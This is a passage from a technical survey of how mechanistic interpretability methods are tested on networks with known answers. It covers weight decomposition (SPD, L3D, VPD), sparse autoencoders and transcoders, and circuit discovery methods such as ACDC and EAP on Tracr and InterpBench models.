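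On the two superposition networks, the cosine similarity rose to 1.000 and the recovered columns had 99% and 101% of the true length. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves the output unchanged, between the two halves of the smaller network. The right answer has seven subcomponents: five for the columns of *W*, and two for the identity matrix, which has rank two and is used on almost every input. SPD found all seven, while APD failed on this network.

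The identity matrix is a good test for unnecessary splitting. A method that only reconstructs activations could keep dividing it into narrower features, one for each kind of input. Extra pieces would not improve a weight decomposition, because they would still have to add up to the same matrix.

SPD also decomposed a network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons spread over three layers. APD had struggled with networks of more than two layers. The results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

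SPD had some help from the known answers in these tests. It returns rank-one pieces of single layers that must be grouped into mechanisms, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey grouped them using what they knew of the networks. For the one-layer network with 100 functions, they also gave SPD exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it is less impressive that the input matrix came out as one subcomponent per function. The superposition result is stronger in this respect, because SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the five-input network and left 15 of them almost empty.

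### An answer key that changed

The two methods gave different results for the one-layer network's output matrix, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, which carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream. APD split it into roughly 100 components, one per function. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were nearly all active together, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey interpret as a single rank-50 mechanism. They believe APD's split was wrong because *k* was poorly chosen.

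The matrix dimensions support SPD's answer. Only 50 numbers enter $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, one from each neuron. If the matrix contained 100 mechanisms, each would have to respond to its own function's pattern of neuron activity and not to the other 99. At most 50 patterns can be separated perfectly in this way in a 50-dimensional space, so removing the unneeded mechanisms would disturb the output, and no ReLU follows to remove the error. The input matrix doesn't have this problem, because its input is a 1,000-dimensional stream.

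Even so, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ can't count as a known mechanism that SPD recovered. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say they were originally unsure which answer was right, and they settled the question partly by looking at SPD's output. That output also depends on the settings. When they raised the penalty on importance too far, SPD split $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ into about one subcomponent per function, much as APD had, although reconstruction got worse.

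Braun and colleagues could not establish whether the network as a whole computes in superposition, which would depend on few inputs being on at once. On this question, the SPD paper refers readers to a 2025 post by Bhagat and colleagues, "Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition". The tester knew which functions the network had learned to approximate, but not how it computed them, because the method was learned in training.

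### The inputs help decide what counts as one mechanism

The best decomposition can change with the inputs even if the weights stay the same. In the five-input superposition network, each input is on 5% of the time, so dividing *W* by columns takes an average of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 active subcomponents per example. Writing *W* as two rank-one pieces and using both whenever any input is on takes more, 2 × (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>) = 0.45. But if each input were on half the time, the columns would take 2.5 and the two pieces 1.94, so SPD's penalty on importance would favour the two pieces. The columns are therefore the correct answer only for sparse inputs.

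The same arithmetic applies to SPD on the two-variable program, whose output is $\sigma(w_1v_1+w_2v_2)$. Suppose the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) occur once each. With one subcomponent per weight, they need one, one and two subcomponents, or four in total. But the two weights feed the same sum, so a single rank-one subcomponent can hold both, and each input then needs only that one, for a total of three. SPD's penalty is therefore lower when the variables are merged, unless $v_1$ and $v_2$ are never true together, in which case the two solutions tie.

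This is a reasonable description of the weights, since the program uses $v_1$ and $v_2$ together in one step. But a tester who listed them as separate variables would record a failure. If earlier layers computed the two variables, their mechanisms might be separable there. Testers should therefore score weight decompositions more against a list of the program's steps, with the weights that carry them out, than against a list of its variables.

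### Factorising gradients as vectors

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, take an approach between weight decomposition and the Fisher factorisation. Their method, L3D, looks for directions in parameter space, which they call subnetworks, but it decomposes gradients and not the weights themselves. For each input *x*, it picks the output $y_r$ of another random input as a reference and computes

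$$G=\nabla_\theta D\big(f(x|\theta),y_r\big)$$

The reference has to be a different output, because the difference between an output and itself is already at its minimum and has a gradient of zero. One learned matrix, $V^{\mathrm{in}}$, converts *G* into a coefficient for each subnetwork. A selection step Λ keeps the largest coefficients in the batch, and a second learned matrix, $V^{\mathrm{out}}$, turns them back into a gradient. Training minimises the relative error:

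$$\frac{\|G-V^{\mathrm{out}}\Lambda V^{\mathrm{in}}G\|}{\|G\|}$$

To save memory and to reflect the expectation that mechanisms are simple, each subnetwork has low rank within each weight matrix.

Like NPEFF, L3D gives every input a set of coefficients on shared parameter directions. NPEFF's Fisher matrix combines the gradients for all the labels, while L3D uses one comparison with a reference at a time. More importantly, NPEFF multiplies each gradient by itself before factorising, and L3D does not. In the two-variable program, L3D therefore doesn't need the low-rank Fisher version's third component, because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

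However, L3D's coefficients can be negative, which creates a different ambiguity. L3D could also use the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), and write (0, 1) as (1, 1) minus (1, 0). If the three inputs are equally common, this takes as many coefficients as the correct answer. The correct answer needs fewer only if (1, 1) is rarer than each of the other two inputs.

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small trained networks:

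| Task | Subnetworks given | Result | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 5 inputs through 2 dimensions | 5 | One per input, nearly parallel to the true directions | 19% |
| Compute 10 weighted sums of 10 inputs through 5 dimensions | 10 | One per input | 6.4% |
| The same with 30 inputs that switch on in groups of 5 | 8 | One per group, and two unused | Not given as a number |
| Square each of 5 inputs, with 4 hidden layers | 5 | One per input | 32% |

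In the second task, the correct weights of the sums are known random numbers between 0 and 3. Chrisman and colleagues compared the weights they recovered from the subnetworks with the correct ones and found that they agreed up to scale, with an *r*² of 0.92. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the network itself, which had to compress ten inputs into five dimensions and may not have learned the sums exactly.

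L3D found the correct parts in the first and last networks, despite errors of 19% in the first and 32% in the last. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference between inputs and much of the 32% error to an overly strict limit on active subnetworks. In the third task, L3D often got stuck unless it had more subnetworks than it needed. Subnetworks of rank one also fitted almost as well as those of the expected rank of five, so the fit could not establish the true rank.

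L3D's subnetworks do not have to sum to the weights, so their signs and sizes are arbitrary. L3D would also return the unused variable $v_3$, and it would miss saturated attention heads for the same reason as NPEFF. Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that local gradients may not work for every circuit. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say that SPD differs from both L3D and the Fisher factorisation mainly because it removes weights directly.

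### From toy networks to transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a trained two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Its input is a random sequence in which a special token appears once early on and again at the end. The network has to output the token that followed the special token the first time. With this architecture, the solution takes two steps. The first head records at each position which token came before it. At the final position, the second head uses this record to find the token that followed the special token and copy it.

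They had to change how SPD predicts importance, because a token's importance can depend on the rest of the sequence. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what comes after "manager", but the original method could give both the same importance. In their version, the predictor can also use information from other positions.

SPD recovered the two steps. Each of the two heads has a query, a key and a value matrix, and SPD found a single subcomponent for five of these six matrices, each active almost only at the expected positions. The query and key results are encouraging for tests on compiled models, because removing the query or key weights makes a head attend equally to every position, and SPD can detect that change even when the gradient is practically zero.

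The sixth matrix, the second head's value matrix, needed 11 subcomponents, about five of them active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because one direction is not enough to distinguish 128 possible tokens. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the 11 subcomponents are one copying mechanism or several. The first head's attention pattern also differed noticeably from the original's (KL divergence 0.385), even though the final outputs agreed closely. Christensen and Smith note that the ground truth is hard to establish even for a transformer this small. A compiled model would help here, because Tracr records which weights carry out the copying step.

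They ran into another problem when they decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences about athletes. Two sentences leave most of the network unused, so training can write a new, smaller circuit into the spare weights instead of finding the original one. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time.

Random masks can also miss errors that cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each move an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Random masks will typically change the output by about 0.03, but removing only the 50 that push it up changes it by 0.5. VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduce in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore searches for the most damaging masks during training. They used it to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One commenter on their online announcement doubts that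 VPD can yet separate two circuits that are both active on a large share of tokens, although in theory the loss should favour doing so.

VPD also comes with an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents, a step the toy tests had left to the researchers. The choice of procedure matters. In Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, grouping subcomponents by whether they were important on the same inputs recovered the known mechanisms. Mayner had instead predicted that grouping them by the similarity of their Fisher gradients would work best.

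Newer versions are mainly meant for larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trains decompositions of models as large as Qwen-3-8b, with about 32 components active at a time. It also requires the values that switch components on to be enough to reconstruct the model's activations, which ties the components to features.

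Nobody has a list of the true mechanisms in models like these, but Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey suggest a way to get a partial one. A tester could insert an identity matrix into a language model and check whether the decomposition returns it as a single high-rank component. The tester could also check the embedding matrix, where each word in the vocabulary should have its own mechanism.

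## Testing sparse autoencoders and transcoders on known features

Weight decomposition looks for a network's mechanisms. A sparse autoencoder looks only for the variables in its activations. It takes an activation vector *a* from one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and computes

$$f=\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

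The entries of *f* are its latents. There are usually more of them than *a* has dimensions, but the function σ sets most of them to zero on any one input. Each latent has a direction, its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and the output $\hat a$ is a bias plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by the latent's value. Training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda S(f)$$

In the standard version, *S* is the sum of the latents' values (an L1 penalty). TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the largest latents. In every version, the person training the autoencoder must choose how many latents should be active on an average input, a number called L0.

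An autoencoder recovers a yes-or-no variable if one latent is active on exactly the inputs where the variable is true and points in the direction that stores the variable. But the loss only rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, so latents that don't match the true variables may achieve a lower loss.

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that an autoencoder models what the activations represent, while a transcoder models a computation and can produce the right output by a different computation from the layer's.

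### Why small programs are a poor test

Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out because InterpBench's one-task networks have too few features to show superposition, and Tracr's networks have no superposition. An autoencoder with 14 latents could copy the 14 dimensions of the `frac_prevs` network, so testing it there would show little about how it handles overlapping directions.

An autoencoder can also fail on this network because minimising its loss can merge two features into one latent. After the first MLP layer, `tokens:x` and `is_x` are always on together. If every latent's direction has length 1, representing them separately adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the L1 penalty. A single latent along the diagonal between them adds only 1.41 and reconstructs them just as well.

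The network's four ordinary tokens and five positions make only 20 combinations. A wide autoencoder can give each combination its own latent, such as "c in position 2". It then needs only one active latent, while representing the program's variables separately would take two, one for the token and one for the position.

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used autoencoders to find the attention heads that belong to a circuit. Their method trains a small autoencoder on the heads' outputs for ten examples, half of which need the circuit. It records the strongest latent for each head on each example and picks the heads whose strongest latents often occur only when the circuit is needed. On three language-model tasks with published circuits, it identified the heads more accurately than three earlier methods in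 all but one comparison. This task does not require recovering variables, because a latent can help identify a head without matching any variable that the network computes.

Networks that run several programs would be a better test than one-task networks, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso stopped before trying autoencoders on theirs. Most tests therefore use either artificial activations or games, where a tester can calculate the true state from the moves.

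### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two transformers from earlier work that predict the next move in a game. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. Both networks receive only lists of moves as input, but linear probes can read the state of the board from their activations. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

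The tester's list contains yes-or-no properties of the board. Chess has 768, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and Othello has 128. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways.

Coverage looks for the best single latent for each property:

$$\mathrm{Cov}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_{t,\,i}F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g)$$

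Here $\mathcal G$ is the list of properties, and $\phi_{i,t}$ is 1 when latent *i* exceeds a fraction *t* of its maximum value. The fraction *t* ranges from 0 to 0.9.

Board reconstruction allows several latents per property. The tester uses 1,000 games to find every latent that predicts a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, the tester marks a property as true whenever any of its latents is active, then computes F1 for the whole board. The best results were as follows.

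| | Autoencoder, randomised network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Splitting would produce the gap between coverage and reconstruction. Suppose four latents each respond to a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and to nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the property's coverage score is only 0.4. Its reconstruction score is 1, because together the four latents respond to every such position.

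The randomised network, used as a control, scored 0.11 for coverage. A latent that was always active would average at most 0.08, because no more than 32 of the 768 chess properties can be true at once. The small difference means that patterns in the moves alone explain little of the trained network's score. The new measures also distinguished autoencoders that the usual measures could not. Doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 improved both coverage and board reconstruction, but the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction showed no difference.

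However, nobody built the board properties into these networks, so they are not ground truth in the way a compiled program's variables are. The probes show that the information is present, but the network may organise it differently. For instance, Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually track "my king" rather than "the white king", so they had to restrict the test to moments just before White's move to avoid penalising such latents. They also chose the properties themselves, so an autoencoder gets no credit for finding one they did not think of.

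Othello may be an unusually hard case for methods that assume sparsity. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that far more dictionary features are active at once in an Othello network than in language models, and that the number grows as the board fills up.

Formal languages allow the same kind of test. A tester can calculate the nesting depth at every position in a string of brackets, for example. But depth is a number, so the tester would have to decide beforehand whether to expect one latent that tracks it or a separate latent for each depth.

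### How correlated features become mixed

With artificial activations, the tester chooses the true feature directions and when each feature is on. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, began with two true features and an autoencoder with a single latent. The features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $f_1$ is on more often. Ideally the latent would represent $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$.

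Suppose $f_2$ occurs only together with $f_1$, as "dog" occurs only together with "animal". Let the latent point at an angle θ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, and leave out the biases. When $f_1$ occurs alone, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. When both occur, it is $1-\sin2\theta$. If these cases have probabilities $P_1$ and $P_{12}$, the average error is

$$P_1\sin^2\theta+P_{12}(1-\sin2\theta)$$

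which is smallest when $\tan2\theta=2P_{12}/P_1$. The best angle is therefore zero only if the features never occur together.

In the experiment, $f_1$ was alone on 20% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on 5%. The formula gives an angle of 13.3° and an error of 0.038, compared with 0.050 for the correct direction. At that angle the latent contains 0.24 times as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$, and the trained autoencoder did learn a latent with about a quarter as much. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. Its form depends on how the features occur together:

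| When $f_2$ occurs | What the latent learns |
|---|---|
| Independently of $f_1$ | $f_1$ only |
| Only with $f_1$ | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ |
| More often with $f_1$ than without | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Less often with $f_1$ than without | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

In the independent case, the decoder bias learned $f_2$ instead, with a strength of 0.2, equal to the share of inputs on which $f_2$ occurred.

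A second latent stops the hedging but can introduce another error, absorption. A latent for American cities may fail to activate on New York, because a New York latent whose direction also includes "American city" can represent both features. Widening the autoencoder reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so no width avoids both.

Hedging also seems to occur in real language models. When Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B and continued training, the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones more than chance would explain. The shift was much smaller in wide autoencoders but still present at 65,536 latents.

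### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an autoencoder mixes features if too few latents can be active at once, even when it has a latent for every feature. In the paper's example, the autoencoder has two latents, and only one can be active at a time. The second latent points along $f_2$. The first can point either along $f_1$ or along a mix of $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4.

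| Input | Share of inputs | Error, first latent correct | Error, first latent mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ alone | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent does worse on $f_1$ alone, but it makes up for this when both features occur. Since $f_2$ never occurs alone here, the autoencoder could reduce the error to zero by keeping the first latent on $f_1$ and pointing the second at the sum of the two features. The low-rank Fisher factorisation makes the same split when it has a separate component for "both true".

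They also prove that the correct directions are not a local optimum whenever some inputs have more true features than the autoencoder can have active latents. The proof does not require the features to be correlated, but in an experiment with five features, an autoencoder whose L0 was slightly too low mixed only the correlated ones. This is probably because the proof covers autoencoders without biases, and a bias can absorb the average contribution of an independent feature, as it did in the single-latent experiment.

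In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were on at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together. At an L0 of 5, these mixed latents gave a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true directions gave 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and that comparison would have favored the mixed latents over the true directions.

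Raising the L0 later in training did not fully correct the wrong latents. Autoencoders whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many of them, whereas those whose L0 was lowered from 20 learned the right ones.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, which rises when several latents each contain part of the same feature. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and autoencoders near that point also did best at detecting known concepts. Most publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The curve can be nearly flat above the right value, though, so this method is better for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for choosing an exact one.

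For a compiled network, the tester can work out the right L0 from the known variables. After the first MLP layer of the `frac_prevs` network, an ordinary token has two active dimensions and an x has three, if the autoencoder's bias accounts for the constant `one`. Setting L0 to match would rule out a wrong L0 as the cause of a failure, but the autoencoder would probably still merge `tokens:x` and `is_x`.

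### Thousands of known features

The synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench* are meant to be closer to a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange 10,880 of its 16,384 features in 128 trees. A feature can be on only if its parent is, and features with the same parent can't be on together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Some features are much more common than others, many are weakly correlated, and an average of 34 are on at a time.

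They trained five kinds of autoencoder on these data, and the one with the best reconstruction did not recover the features best. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the input using only their first few latents, matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose their latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. They had the best reconstruction but matched the features poorly.

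When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, matching pursuit reconstructed the data even better but matched the features less closely. It was apparently using the accidental overlaps to fit the data. If the features had been unknown, the better reconstruction would have looked like progress.

No autoencoder fully recovered the features, although every feature was a linear direction, as these methods assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem is the autoencoders rather than the assumption. This is fair, but the standard test also gives an autoencoder only a quarter as many latents as there are features, which makes some hedging almost inevitable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that autoencoders for language models also have too few latents.

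Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they use on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection. Chanin tested three kinds of score on synthetic data, using 35 autoencoders whose true quality was known, deliberately damaged autoencoders, and a perfect autoencoder built from the true directions. The other scores couldn't be tested this way because they need real text or a real language model.

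Two scores ranked autoencoders poorly when the tester removed many latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the tester removes the latents linked to it. When the tester removed many latents, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers still work. When the tester removed 500 latents on Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training, even though training should improve an autoencoder.

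The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents predict a labelled concept. Even this score did not reliably distinguish variants of the same kind of autoencoder. When Chanin trained four similar variants from three random starts each, the best variant on several common scores changed with every start. Small differences in these scores are therefore weak evidence that one autoencoder has found more of a model's true features than another.

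### The right output by the wrong computation

Olah's note, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a transcoder that goes wrong in a way its output doesn't reveal. The layer it imitates computes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each entry of the training data is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The faithful answer is known to be two latents for each entry, one for positive values and one for negative values. The transcoder learned almost exactly these latents.

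Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, *p*, has a 1 in its first three entries and 0 in the rest. The transcoder now learned an extra latent, which Olah calls a datapoint feature:

$$y\mathrel{+}=p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, $p\cdot x$ is 3 on the repeated input *p*, so the latent has the value 1 and correctly outputs *p*. If only one of the first three entries is on, $p\cdot x$ is at most 1 and the latent stays off. This solution needs only one active latent on *p*, while the faithful solution needs three, so its sparsity penalty is lower. The ordinary latents for those three entries rotated so that they no longer responded to *p*. The transcoder had therefore memorised *p*, although the original layer treats it like any other input.

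A small change to the input exposes the difference. If the first entry of *p* falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1) in the first three places. The datapoint feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because it depends only on the sum. The Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input, shows the same thing. For the first three entries at *p*, the two tables are

$$J_{\mathrm{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\mathrm{datapoint}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

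Olah measures memorisation by taking a latent's output along *p* and subtracting its largest output along any one of the three entries. The datapoint feature outputs (1, 1, 1), so it scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. A faithful latent that outputs (1, 0, 0) gets 0.58 − 1, which is negative and counts as 0. The total score depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was. When either was zero, memorising had no benefit.

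The proposed remedy is to penalise differences between the two Jacobians during training:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

In the example above, this penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing whole Jacobians would be far too slow for a large model, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant. With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the latents for the three repeated entries remained slightly rotated.

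Matching the Jacobian may be harder to use as a remedy on a language model. A transcoder could match it with little sparsity penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative biases, which change quickly with the input but are barely active. Superposition causes another problem. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian contains one large term for the feature and nine small ones for the others. A good transcoder should leave out the small terms, so it should not match the Jacobian perfectly. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

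Compiled programs would be a natural next test. Their small vocabularies and short inputs make activations repeat very often, which is one of the two conditions for datapoint features. The tester can also compute the true Jacobian from the weights.

Olah also notes that an ordinary transcoder can't depart very far from the network's computation, because it has to match the network after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because their latents can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small network that computes a known logical function in several steps. The transcoders could replace the chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. For example, if a network computes *b* from *a* and then *c* from *b*, a shortcut computes *c* directly from *a*. The output is still right, but the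 explanation omits *b*.

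## Testing circuit discovery on known connections

A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step misrepresents which steps feed into which. Circuit discovery methods look for these connections directly. They treat a network as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output. Every block adds its result to the residual stream, where any later block can read it, so each node has a possible edge to every node after it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

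To test the edge from node *u* to node *v*, the tester replaces *u*'s contribution to *v* with the value it has on a second, corrupted input. Every other node that reads *u* still gets the original value. If the output barely changes, the edge is probably not part of the circuit.

### How each method chooses edges

Suppose two heads supply the same fact, and either one is enough. Their values *a* and *b* are 1 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the network's score for the right answer is *m* = min(*a* + *b*, 1). The edges from both heads belong to the circuit.

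ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), Conmy and colleagues' method, removes edges one at a time. It starts with the whole graph *G* and works back from the output. At each node it tries removing each incoming edge from the current graph *H*, and makes the removal permanent if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\mathrm{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

where τ is a threshold that the user sets. In the example, removing *a* leaves *m* at 1, so ACDC deletes that edge. Removing *b* as well would bring *m* down to 0, so *b* stays. ACDC finds only one of the two edges, and which one depends on the order in which it tries them.

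Subnetwork probing learns a mask by gradient descent. Each node gets a number between 0 and 1 that blends its normal value with its corrupted one. The loss adds the change in the output to a penalty on the number of nodes kept. After training, the method rounds every number to 0 or 1, and an edge counts as part of the circuit if both of its nodes are kept. A later version gives each edge its own mask. Either version would tend to keep only one of the two heads, because keeping the second adds to the penalty without bringing the output closer to normal.

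Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from a gradient:

$$\mathrm{EAP}(u,v)=(a_u-a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are *u*'s outputs on the normal and corrupted inputs, and $a_v$ is the input to *v*. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, whereas ACDC takes a forward pass for every edge it tests. But in the example, *a* + *b* is 2, and min(*a* + *b*, 1) is flat at that point. The gradient is therefore zero, and both edges score 0.

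EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over *Z* steps between the corrupted and the normal input:

$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u,v)=(a_u-a'_u)\cdot\frac1Z\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\bigg|_{e'+\frac zZ(e-e')}$$

where *e* and *e*′ are the token embeddings of the two inputs. If *a* and *b* rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the way, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the steps and 0 for the rest. Both edges then score about 0.5, and the method finds the whole circuit. A more expensive version interpolates the internal activations of each layer instead of the embeddings.

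### The first tests on compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr networks. The circuit for `frac_prevs` has 10 edges at the level of heads and MLP blocks, and the circuit for the other network, which reverses a list, has 15. They compared ACDC with subnetwork probing and with HISP, an older pruning method that ranks nodes by a gradient score much like attribution patching. They made the corrupted inputs by shuffling the dataset, so that each input was paired with a different one. They also had to randomise the position embeddings, because a component that depends only on position has the same value on both inputs and would otherwise look irrelevant.

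The table gives the area under the ROC curve for edges, first when values were replaced with corrupted ones and then with zeros.

| Method | `frac_prevs`, corrupted | Reversal, corrupted | `frac_prevs`, zeros | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.193 | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.577 |

On reversal, ACDC did better than both other methods with zeros, but HISP was well ahead with corrupted values. The claim in the paper's main text that ACDC did better than both is therefore true only with zeros.

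Conmy and colleagues drew the curves by assuming the worst case between measured points, which amounts to giving no credit for ties. This partly explains the scores near 0.2, which look worse than guessing. A method that kept a random half of the edges and offered no other threshold would score 0.25 under this rule.

ACDC's perfect scores when it replaces activations with zeros are probably due largely to the compiler. Most activations in a compiled network are already zero, so setting an unneeded one to zero changes nothing. In InterpBench's semi-synthetic models, zeroing a node outside the circuit can ruin the output, so replacing activations with zeros would be a poor choice there.

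Conmy and colleagues also tested the methods on three circuits that earlier researchers had mapped by hand in language models. ACDC did best on all three when it used corrupted values and KL divergence, with areas of 0.853 to 0.982. They warn that these hand-made maps probably include some unnecessary edges and omit important ones. They also ran the methods on networks with scrambled weights. Subnetwork probing and HISP could still find subgraphs that improved the score, which suggests these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that aren't there.

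### Five methods on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues had enough networks to compare methods statistically. They ran ACDC, both versions of subnetwork probing, EAP and EAP-IG on their 16 main models, and computed the area under the ROC curve for edges for each method on each model. The methods can separate a head's queries, keys and values, but the training had fixed only the role of whole heads, so Gupta and colleagues merged the three before scoring.

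| ACDC compared with | *p*-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting half. ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing. The earlier paper had tested only five circuits, too few to settle that comparison. Plain EAP did worst by a wide margin.

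Gupta and colleagues name the Mann-Whitney test, but their published *p*-values fit a signed-rank test. The Mann-Whitney test does not pair scores from the same model, and with 16 scores per method it would give a *p*-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.541, which they report as significant. A signed-rank test compares two methods model by model, which would explain why 0.541 is significant and 0.555 is not. If they used that test, ACDC's lead over edge-level probing was small but fairly consistent. Edge-level probing must also have beaten EAP on every model, because the *p*-value for that comparison, 0.000031, is the smallest that a signed-rank test can give with 16 pairs.

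Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. The data are compatible with that, but 16 models are too few to rule out a modest difference. Node-level probing was also at a disadvantage, because the rule for converting nodes into edges adds an edge between any two nodes it keeps, even if the true circuit doesn't connect them.

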